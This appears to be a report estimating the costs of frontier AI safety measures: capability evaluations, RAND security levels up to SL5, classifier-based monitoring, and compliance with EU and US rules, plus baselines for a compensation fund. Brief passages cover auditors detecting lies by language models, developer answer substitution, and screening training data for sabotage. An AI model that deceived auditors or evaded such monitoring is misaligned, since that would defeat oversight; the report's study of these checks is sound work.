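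More computing does not always improve a model's results. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because the models could not check their answers as they could when running code. Kapoor and colleagues also found that accuracy often fell when models were told to reason more, though they tested older models. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking where a model stops solving harder tasks. A fund could use this budget to limit its spending, but only on tests where improvement levels off.

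Rare successes also increase the cost. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3/p when p is small. An evaluator needs 29 attempts to find an ability that appears one time in ten, and 299 to find one that appears one time in a hundred. At $10 per run, the second search costs $2,990 for each task. A criminal who can retry cheaply may need only one success, so an evaluator can't dismiss a success rate of 1 per cent.

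### What happens to an old price list

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) analysed five benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, and about half as fast two years later.

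If the price falls 13-fold per year, it falls 169-fold in two years. But an evaluator gets this saving only when it can switch to a cheaper model that performs equally well. A safety test has to use the model that the developer wants to release, and new models are often expensive. Token prices for Claude Opus fell by only two-thirds between version 4.1 and version 4.6.

Suppose a fund set a rate of $100 per run in December 2024 and never changed it. By December 2026, the true cost could be very different depending on what the evaluator had to do:

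| Work in December 2026 | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|
| Reach the 2024 score with the cheapest suitable model | 0.59 |
| Test a new model with the same number of tokens, at a third of the old token price | 33 |
| Test a new model with 20 times as many tokens, at a third of the old token price | 667 |

The 20-fold increase matches AISI's change from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The old rate is therefore 169 times too high for the first job and almost seven times too low for the last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that a fixed level of performance became cheaper while the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold per year.

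*Video2World* (2026) tested nine methods on 222 tasks in which agents had to build interactive simulations from videos. Model fees came to about $9,700, or $4.85 per attempt, compared with HAL's 2025 average of $1.84. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but evaluators' costs have clearly not fallen 13-fold in a year.

The falling price is also a reason to run expensive tests early. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars per year, and argued that it would give advance notice of abilities that many more people could soon afford. If an attack costs $1,150 in computing today and the price falls 13-fold per year, it will cost about $88 next year and $7 the year after. An evaluator who stops at $88 today would miss an ability that almost anyone will be able to afford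 in a year.

### Who performs and pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers performed 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves. A small group of outside organisations did much of the rest, and some of them received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided most of the outside funding.

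These figures are counts of evaluations. A human trial with hundreds of people and an automated quiz each count as one, so outsiders could account for much more or less than 32 per cent of the spending. The study also depends on what developers and funders choose to disclose.

Public institutes such as AISI test models at taxpayers' expense. Their budgets overstate the cost of an evaluation because they also cover research, such as AISI's studies of token limits. AISI's figure of $10 per run leaves out the cost of designing the tasks and interpreting the results, so it understates the total.

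Developers largely decide what outside evaluators test, who does the testing and who pays, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often have to share one connection with a usage limit. A pooled fund like the one proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* could make evaluators less dependent on developers, but would not by itself give them more time or access.

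The law is beginning to require more work by outside auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Most outside evaluators still have no access to a developer's live internal systems.

Auditing a whole company is a much larger job than testing one model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, describing the first as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Higher levels require more private records, staff interviews and access to the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues also warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so a yearly payment may not cover all the work needed.

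### How access changes the cost

An auditor who cannot see inside a model can sometimes compensate by collecting more data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this trade-off for three tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many questions it could ask.

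In one task, the auditor had to detect lies by four openly available language models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.92 with 100 labelled conversations and a view of one internal layer, but 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's internal activity. If each labelled conversation cost $5 to prepare, a developer's refusal to open that layer would raise the cost from $500 to $15,000 for a slightly worse result.

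Additional access helped little when the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, because the model's outputs already showed this. But access was essential for detecting a developer that secretly substituted one answer for another. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better at this than guessing, no matter how much data it had.

These were simulated audits. Two of the tasks used small models that the researchers had trained, and the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. The exact exchange rates therefore probably won't apply to frontier models. But a developer can make its evaluation more expensive by restricting access, and a fund that reimburses evaluators' costs would pay the extra cost.

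An investigation may cost little because its scope was restricted. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. At $1,000 per person per day, their time would cost $18,000. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### A unit price for one test suite

A fund could set a unit price, a fixed sum per verified piece of work, for a clearly defined set of tests. This example uses AISI's suite of 78 hacking tasks, with eight runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. One model therefore needs 624 runs. The formula is:

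unit price = R(c + m) + wD + B/L

R is the number of runs, c is the model fee per run, and m is the cost of an isolated machine per run. D is the number of staff days, w is the daily rate, B is the cost of building the tasks, and L is the number of models that evaluators can test before they have to replace the tasks.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 624 runs at AISI's average of $10 | 6,240 |
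| Isolated machines | 624 runs at $2 | 1,248 |
| Staff | 30 days at $1,000 for setting up, checking records and reporting | 30,000 |
| Building the tasks | 78 tasks at $5,000, shared among 10 models | 39,000 |
| Total | | 76,488 |

Only the number of tasks, the token limit and the $10 average come from AISI, and the average may not hold for the whole suite. The other figures are assumptions, but they make it possible to see which costs matter most:

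| Change to the example | Unit price ($) |
|---|---|
| None | 76,500 |
| Model fees fall 13-fold | 70,700 |
| Every run costs $57.50 in model fees | 106,100 |
| The tasks last for only two models | 232,500 |
| Evaluators make 299 runs per task | 348,900 |

A 13-fold fall in model fees reduces the price by less than 8 per cent. If developers train their models on the tasks, or new models solve them too easily, evaluators have to replace the tasks sooner and the price triples. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because staff would also have many more records to check.

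Evaluators need enough access to the model to finish their tests. If every run used its full 50 million tokens, the suite would require 31.2 billion tokens. An evaluator with five days before release would have to process about 4.3 million tokens per minute, day and night, which could be impossible on a shared connection with a usage limit.

The example also assumes that an outside evaluator pays the developer's public prices. A developer that tests its own model pays only for the chips, power and staff needed to run it, though it may also lose sales by using the chips this way. A fund that paid the developer at public prices could therefore give it a profit on its own safety test.

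Another risk of a fixed sum is that an evaluator can keep the money it saves by lowering the token limit or using a weaker scaffold, which will usually also make the model look less dangerous. A developer testing its own model would benefit from both the savings and the more favorable result. The unit would therefore have to specify the token limit, the number of runs and the scaffold, and the fund would need complete records of the runs to check that the evaluator had met these specifications.

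## What do security hardening, monitoring and reporting cost?

Security hardening is probably the most expensive of these duties, but nobody appears to have published how much the strictest protection adds to the cost of a data centre. The cost of monitoring depends mainly on how heavily people use a model. There are many more estimates of paperwork costs, but most cover ordinary businesses, and people often quote the best-known European figures without their assumptions.

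### Five levels of security

The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centre, outside security reviews |
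| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, restricted software for using them, expert break-in tests |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate network, shielded rooms, special chips, intensive staff vetting |

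The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. SL1 costs little because modern cloud services already include much of it. From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that an attacker may be an employee or know of unreported software flaws. No developer publishes its level. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

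These definitions are too loose to base cost estimates on. SL3, for example, includes break-in tests by an elite outside team with "substantial funding", which one company might take to mean $200,000 and another $5 million. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most common existing standards do not fit AI training sites, so developers either treat these sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, offers only basic recommendations.

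### What SL5 requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of requirements for the top level, SL5, written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the main AI companies. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

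The buildings resemble those where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. The standard bans wireless devices and allows windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

The computers inside have no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in a more isolated area, called a Weight Enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy them. But the limit also applies to the developer, which must move larger files between sites on encrypted disks, so it may be unable to train one model across several sites.

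The chips must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. A chip maker has to add this protection before it finalises a design, so developers can't order it on demand. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

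The company sorts staff into five tiers by access. It rescreens the lowest tier every 18 months and the highest every 13. Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year. This equals about ten full-time jobs, or $2.5 million a year if each costs $250,000.

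Some requirements have no price because nobody knows how to meet them. The developer must screen all outside data for content designed to sabotage or manipulate its models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

A developer could lower the cost by protecting less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site that only runs finished models. A company could build one with proven technology, but would have to accept fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. Protecting the developer's research ideas as well would be much harder. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these exist in code, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation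 can reveal some of them. A duty to protect them would therefore cover most of the company, not just a data centre.

### Pricing the increment

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the only published figure for SL5. It proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 facilities for "tens of billions" of dollars. This is the total cost of the facilities, not the incremental cost of securing them, and the largest ordinary data centres also cost tens of billions. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or between $7 billion and $13 billion depending on whether the equipment lasts seven years or three. That spread implies equipment worth about $30 billion. Nevo's figure could therefore include a very large security premium or a fairly small one.

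An engineer would price the extra items one by one. Epoch AI's model turns purchases into yearly costs with a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to cover the item and its financing. The factor is 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers, which wear out sooner. The yearly increment is then:

increment = 0.13B + 0.24E + S + qC

B is the extra cost of the building, E is the extra cost of equipment, and S is the yearly cost of extra staff. C is the yearly cost of the ordinary site, and q is the share of its computing power that security measures use.

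A 100-megawatt site costs about $850 million a year at Epoch AI's rate. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned estimate, puts construction without servers at $12.5 million per megawatt, or $1.25 billion for this site. Ordinary security is a small part of such a project, at about 3 per cent of capital costs in *AI Datacentres*, an unsigned breakdown for a 28-megawatt Australian site.

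SL5 construction would cost more, but no public data show how much. As a rough comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites estimates that quality rules account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. Suppose SL5 adds $400 million to the building and $100 million to the equipment, requires 100 more staff at $250,000 each, and uses 4 per cent of the site's computing.

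| Yearly increment ($ million) | New site | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 52 | 104 |
| Equipment | 24 | 24 |
| Staff | 25 | 25 |
| Lost computing | 34 | 34 |
| Six-month shutdown | 0 | 33 |
| Total | 135 | 220 |

The increment is 16 per cent of the site's yearly cost if the owner builds security in from the start, and 26 per cent if the owner adds it later. The retrofit column assumes that construction work costs twice as much in a finished building. The shutdown figure comes from Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which estimates that opening a 100-megawatt site a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. Half of that, spread over the life of the building, is about $33 million a year. A shutdown could cost more than a late opening, because the servers would already be installed and losing value.

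Replacing old chips could cost far more than any of these items. If the site's $3 billion of servers lack the required protection and have two years of use left, replacing them early would waste up to $1.4 billion. The owner could recover some of this by moving the old servers to a less secure site, and a fund should deduct their value there. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it. A fund that paid for retrofits without a cut-off date could therefore reward companies for building insecure sites first.

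All the security premiums in this example are assumptions, and the base cost is uncertain too. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* warns that costs for AI sites vary widely and that extensive global benchmark data do not yet exist. A fund couldn't find the increment by comparing the total costs of a secure site and an ordinary one. Changing the expected life of the servers alone moves Epoch AI's estimate for a 1-gigawatt site by $6 billion a year, while this example's security increment, scaled to that size, is $1.35 billion. Separate quotes for shielding, doors and guards would be much more reliable.

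Lost computing time would be the hardest cost to check, because only the developer knows how fast its system would have run without the security measures. According to FAI, monitoring tools designed for office networks may not cope with the traffic between AI chips, and stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

### Monitoring costs

Some monitoring costs stay about the same however many people use a model. A developer needs software to collect records, engineers to maintain it, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. Other costs rise with use, because the developer has to screen each exchange, store a log of it and have someone review any alert. The total is roughly:

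monitoring cost = F + N(hc + l + rtw)

F is the fixed cost and N is the number of exchanges per year. Generating an answer costs c, and screening adds a share h of that cost. Storing one log costs l. A share r of exchanges needs human review, which takes t hours at an hourly wage of w.

Most screening relies on classifiers, smaller AI models that look for dangerous requests and answers. The AI company Anthropic has published figures for the extra computing they need. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported an overhead of 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) put the overhead of a newer system at about 1 per cent. The overhead fell mainly because the newer system screens all traffic with a check that needs very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

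Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to generate, a log costs 0.01 cents to store, and one exchange in 10,000 needs a five-minute review by someone who costs $60 an hour. Suppose also that fixed costs are $3 million.

| Yearly cost ($ million) | 1 billion exchanges | 10 billion exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff and software | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Screening at 23.7 per cent | 2.4 | 23.7 |
| Logs | 0.1 | 1.0 |
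| Reviews | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 32.7 |
| Total with screening at 1 per cent | 3.7 | 10.0 |

Screening accounts for most of the larger developer's bill with the older classifier, but human review accounts for half of it with the newer one, so the rate of alerts then matters much more than the price of computing. If one exchange in 1,000 needed review instead of one in 10,000, the larger developer's reviews would cost $50 million.

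A single price per exchange would suit few developers. In the example with the newer classifier, monitoring costs 0.1 cents per exchange for the larger developer and 0.37 cents for the smaller one. A company with only 10 million exchanges a year would pay about 30 cents per exchange, nearly all of it for fixed costs. But reimbursing each developer's actual overhead would give a company that kept the older classifier about 24 times as much for screening as one that switched.

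### Where the 17 per cent and €400,000 came from

The two most quoted estimates of what the EU AI Act costs are both based on one study. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, prepared it with two consultancies for the European Commission, which proposed the Act in April 2021. That July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study's numbers in a widely reported paper, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also estimated that a small or medium-sized company with a "high-risk" AI system would face costs of up to €400,000.

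CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) disputed both claims. The 17 per cent was the extra cost of a high-risk system for a company that did not yet meet any of the requirements. High-risk systems are those with certain sensitive uses, such as assessing students. CEPS had assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 per cent. The €31 billion seems to have come from applying the 17 per cent to all AI investment. Applying it to only 10 per cent of that investment gives about €3.1 billion, and the figure is lower still because many companies already do some of the required work.

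The €400,000 was probably the cost of setting up a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to check and document its work, plus the cost of maintaining it for a year. CEPS had estimated that a new system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper set-up figure plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400. But a company that already had such a system would not need a new one, and a company that set one up for its first product could use it for later ones.

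Mueller defended including this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, so counting them would be "misleading". The two sides disagreed about the baseline. An average for all companies would be wrong both for a medical-device maker with an established quality system, which might have almost no incremental cost, and for a new company with six employees, which might have to pay the full €330,000.

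Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* notes that the Commission's assessment also sometimes left out categories of cost that the study behind it had counted. Readers who treat the two documents as one can easily combine figures based on different assumptions.

The old estimates remain in use. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still write that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total expense, and mention €400,000 for some types. The newer figures come from the industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts operating costs at €300,000 a year, certification at more than €200,000 and staff at €100,000. This appears to be the same study, based on interviews with 23 European AI companies, that *Making digital regulation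 work* describes. Those companies know their own costs well but have an interest in lighter rules.

### An estimate for general-purpose models

A fund can infer little about frontier developers' costs from the high-risk figures, because frontier models have no single use. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) separately estimated costs for general-purpose models, using the strictest version of the rules then under negotiation. The estimate was intended to include only the cost of measures that developers were not already taking.

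For the smallest models it considered, The Future Society assumed that five extra employees would spend three months on internal evaluations, at a cost of €362,500. It estimated that outside evaluations would cost €101,162, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The €360,000 figure relies on the same €330,000 estimate from 2021. For larger models, it assumed that internal evaluations would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

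| Model, by computing operations used in training | Investment (€ million) | Compliance (€ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | 457 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁶ | 1,993 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

The share falls because investment grows about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The share also depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the purchase of all the chips, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. Measured against the reported training cost of $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4, the same compliance cost would be about 1.4 per cent, more than six times the published share.

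The compliance figures are probably too low for 2026. One large human trial of the kind Amazon ran could use up the allowance for outside evaluations. The estimate also leaves out security hardening, although the draft rules required "appropriate" cybersecurity. But even if the true paperwork and testing costs were ten times higher, they would still be less than 1 per cent of the investment in the largest model.

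### Estimates for US rules

American regulators usually estimate the cost of a task by multiplying the hours it will take by a wage. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two Californian privacy rules and a proposed federal rule on reporting advanced AI models. For a privacy risk assessment, the state's economists assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business in the first year. A business that hired a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same work.

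The number of businesses affects the total even more. The first-year cost is $89 million if the rule applies to a quarter of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law, and $354 million if it applies to all of them. The state used the average of its three scenarios, $207 million. Rinehart objects that the estimate for a rule meant for every business should assume that every business complies.

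The federal rule, from the Commerce Department under President Biden, would have covered at most 15 companies, which makes it more relevant to frontier developers. The department expected quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. At the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. Business groups called the department's estimate far too low, and one technology executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. However, her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she had no obvious experience of running a frontier developer.

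Rinehart then asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed.

| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official estimates are systematically too low. The table only partly supports this, since ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one for the federal rule and mostly below it for automated decisions. The models had no company records to work from, and their estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four. Their estimates for later years were closer together, and for the risk assessment all three were at least 40 hours a year, compared with the state's 18 to 36.

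Some of Rinehart's dollar totals are also much too high for the official inputs. Rinehart puts the risk assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, but the official inputs of $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most $765 million.

Checking old estimates against what companies later spent would give better evidence, but agencies rarely do this. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. A fund that relied on official estimates could therefore overpay or underpay.

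### Automated compliance

AI could make much of this work cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI agents will be able to run safety tests, write the required reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. If an agent did 80 per cent of the work on a 120-hour Californian risk assessment and an employee spent 12 hours checking it, the human time would fall to 36 hours. At the state's wage, the cost would fall from $6,768 to about $2,030 plus a charge for the agent.

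Other tasks would stay expensive. A software agent cannot guard a data centre or replace the people in a test that requires human participants. It also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a required six-month wait before a developer publishes a model's weights. Automation would therefore reduce paperwork costs much more than it would reduce the cost of SL5.

The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which lawmakers would pass a rule now but companies would have to follow it only once AI had brought the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect small companies from high early costs. But it could leave the public without protection for years if the AI tools that lower the cost arrived late, and someone would still have to measure the cost to know when the trigger had been met.

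Marino and Lane want software to correct compliance problems as well as find them. One program, the Inspector, would continually check an AI system against the law, and another, the Mechanic, would fix any problems the Inspector found. The most dangerous error would be a false finding of compliance, because the Mechanic would then do nothing. The Inspector would also need accurate information from suppliers that may not be honest, and researchers have not yet worked out how to verify that information remotely. Checking the tools that write compliance reports would probably use up some of the money they save.

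### Costs outside the accounts

The profit a developer loses when a test delays a release depends on what its customers do in the meantime. Suppose a model would bring in $100 million a month and cost $60 million a month to run, and a test delays its release by a month. The developer loses $40 million of profit if its customers go elsewhere for that month. It loses less if they postpone their purchases, and more if they sign long contracts with a rival. An accountant can confirm how long the delay lasted, but not what customers would have done without it.

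Security can also slow research. Inside a Weight Enclave, SL5 bans interactive programming and requires all code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs. If this made 200 researchers 10 per cent less productive and each cost $1 million a year, the wasted pay would be $20 million a year. The lost discoveries could be worth far more than that, or nothing. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by allowing experiments with untested code in a separate part of the secure network.

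Economists can sometimes estimate such losses for a whole market. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps from Google's app store and reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third. The researchers could find this effect because they had data on many apps before and after the law. A fund would have to estimate the loss for one developer and one model, usually with nothing similar to compare it with.

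A safety measure can also make a model less capable. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The news site The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot later published the model's weights. A developer that publishes weights can't monitor everyone who uses its model, so removing dangerous knowledge beforehand is one of the few protections it has.

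Moonshot could invoice a fund for the staff and computing it used to find and remove the material. Charging for the lost 9.5 points would be much harder. The new model scored 48 points higher than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent. It lost points only in comparison with a version trained on the full data, and a fund would have to trust the developer's account of how well that version performed.

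The points also have no market price. Some customers would have used the missing skill to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they may now pay for a different model. Others would have used it to break into someone else's computers, which removing the data was meant to prevent. A fund could estimate the cost of restoring the score, but restoring it would undo the protection. Paying for each lost point would give developers a reason to make a model as good at hacking as possible before making it safer, much as the chemical plants could earn more by producing extra waste gas to destroy.

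## What would an AI developer have spent anyway?

Nobody can observe a developer's baseline directly, so a fund has to use a substitute figure. For a hypothetical developer with safety costs of $100 million a year, four substitutes lead to payments of $100 million, $55 million, $28 million and $5 million. Companies' accounts do little to narrow this range, because their published spending breakdowns have no line for safety.

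### One developer, four baselines

Suppose the developer's government joins an international agreement that requires slightly more than the leading AI companies already do, and complying costs the developer $100 million a year. The fund could compare this cost with no safety spending, the developer's spending in the year before the agreement, what domestic law requires, or common industry practice.

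| Yearly spending ($ million) | No safety spending | Before the agreement | Domestic law | Industry practice | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Security hardening | 0 | 30 | 42 | 58 | 60 |
| Monitoring and reporting | 0 | 7 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 0 | 45 | 72 | 95 | 100 |
| Payment from the fund | 100 | 55 | 28 | 5 | |

A baseline of zero, which assumes the developer would otherwise have spent nothing, is easy to apply but implausible for most of the costs, since the developer would pay for measures such as locked server rooms anyway. Zero is more realistic for some reporting costs. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone.

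An auditor can check the developer's earlier spending against invoices and payrolls, but the figure goes out of date. If the safety budget would have grown by 30 per cent a year anyway, $45 million would have become $76 million after two years, and a fund that still used $45 million would overpay by $31 million. A developer that knows the reference year in advance can also increase its payments by postponing work. Moving $10 million of testing out of that year would raise the payment by $10 million in every year that the fund uses the figure.

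Baselines based on law or industry practice depend less on one company's records. But the fund must then decide what the law requires and which practices count as common, even when the answers aren't obvious.

### What existing law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the law covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outsiders and protect model weights. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their frameworks.

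The legal baseline therefore depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose the invented developer has promised security measures that cost $42 million, and a rival has promised measures that cost $15 million. Both obey the same statute, but a fund that paid each to reach the $60 million standard would give the invented developer $18 million and the rival $45 million. A developer that expects a fund to open has a reason to rewrite its framework and promise less.

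The European Union's AI Act sets more definite standards. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories must at least defend their models against insiders and non-state attackers, which roughly matches RAND's SL3. The cost of raising security from that level to SL5 would count as additional.

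Signatories must also hire outside evaluators for a new model, and the Code recommends giving the evaluators at least 20 business days of access. Signatories are exempt if the model is as safe as an existing one or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. Meta did not sign the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. This would make it harder for a fund to estimate how much the law already requires Meta to spend.

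New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, rather than the usual 15 days, to report a critical incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York bills. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Outside evaluation can therefore be an additional cost in one state and part of the legal baseline in another.

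CSIS also found that the strictest bills failed, while those that became law mostly matched what companies were already doing. A treaty modelled on these laws would probably have a small incremental cost for the leading developers.

If the fund looks only at domestic law, it may also pay for work that a developer must do anyway to sell abroad. For example, a Canadian company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's threshold, but it comes under the EU's rules once it offers the model there. The Multilateral Fund reduces grants to exporters for a similar reason. The choice of threshold affects many models. Using Epoch AI's data for May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more above only the EU's.

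A legal baseline also assumes that companies obey the law. RAISE caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example, the law adds $27 million to the developer's yearly costs, so a company that cared only about money might risk a fine. Enforcement makes the assumption safer. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated team in November.

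*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, defends transparency-based laws because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason for legislators to leave the technical standard open. But doing so also leaves the baseline undefined, so a fund would have to set it using its own judgement.

### What other companies do

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares what the policies contain.

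| Element of the policy | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to find a model's full abilities | 7 |

If "common" means more than half of these companies, every element in the table belongs in the baseline. But the table records only promises. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. By that count, such tests are not common practice and don't belong in the baseline. If they account for $12 million of the $18 million evaluation baseline, removing them raises the invented developer's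 payment from $5 million to $17 million.

An industry baseline also treats companies that lag behind as if they had already caught up. The invented developer spent $45 million a year before the agreement. With a baseline of $95 million, it would have to pay for the other $50 million a year itself. This might be fair for a rich company that had neglected safety, but it would be harder to justify for a small developer in a country with no AI rules. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, so a fund would also have to decide whether mostly American policies describe common practice in China.

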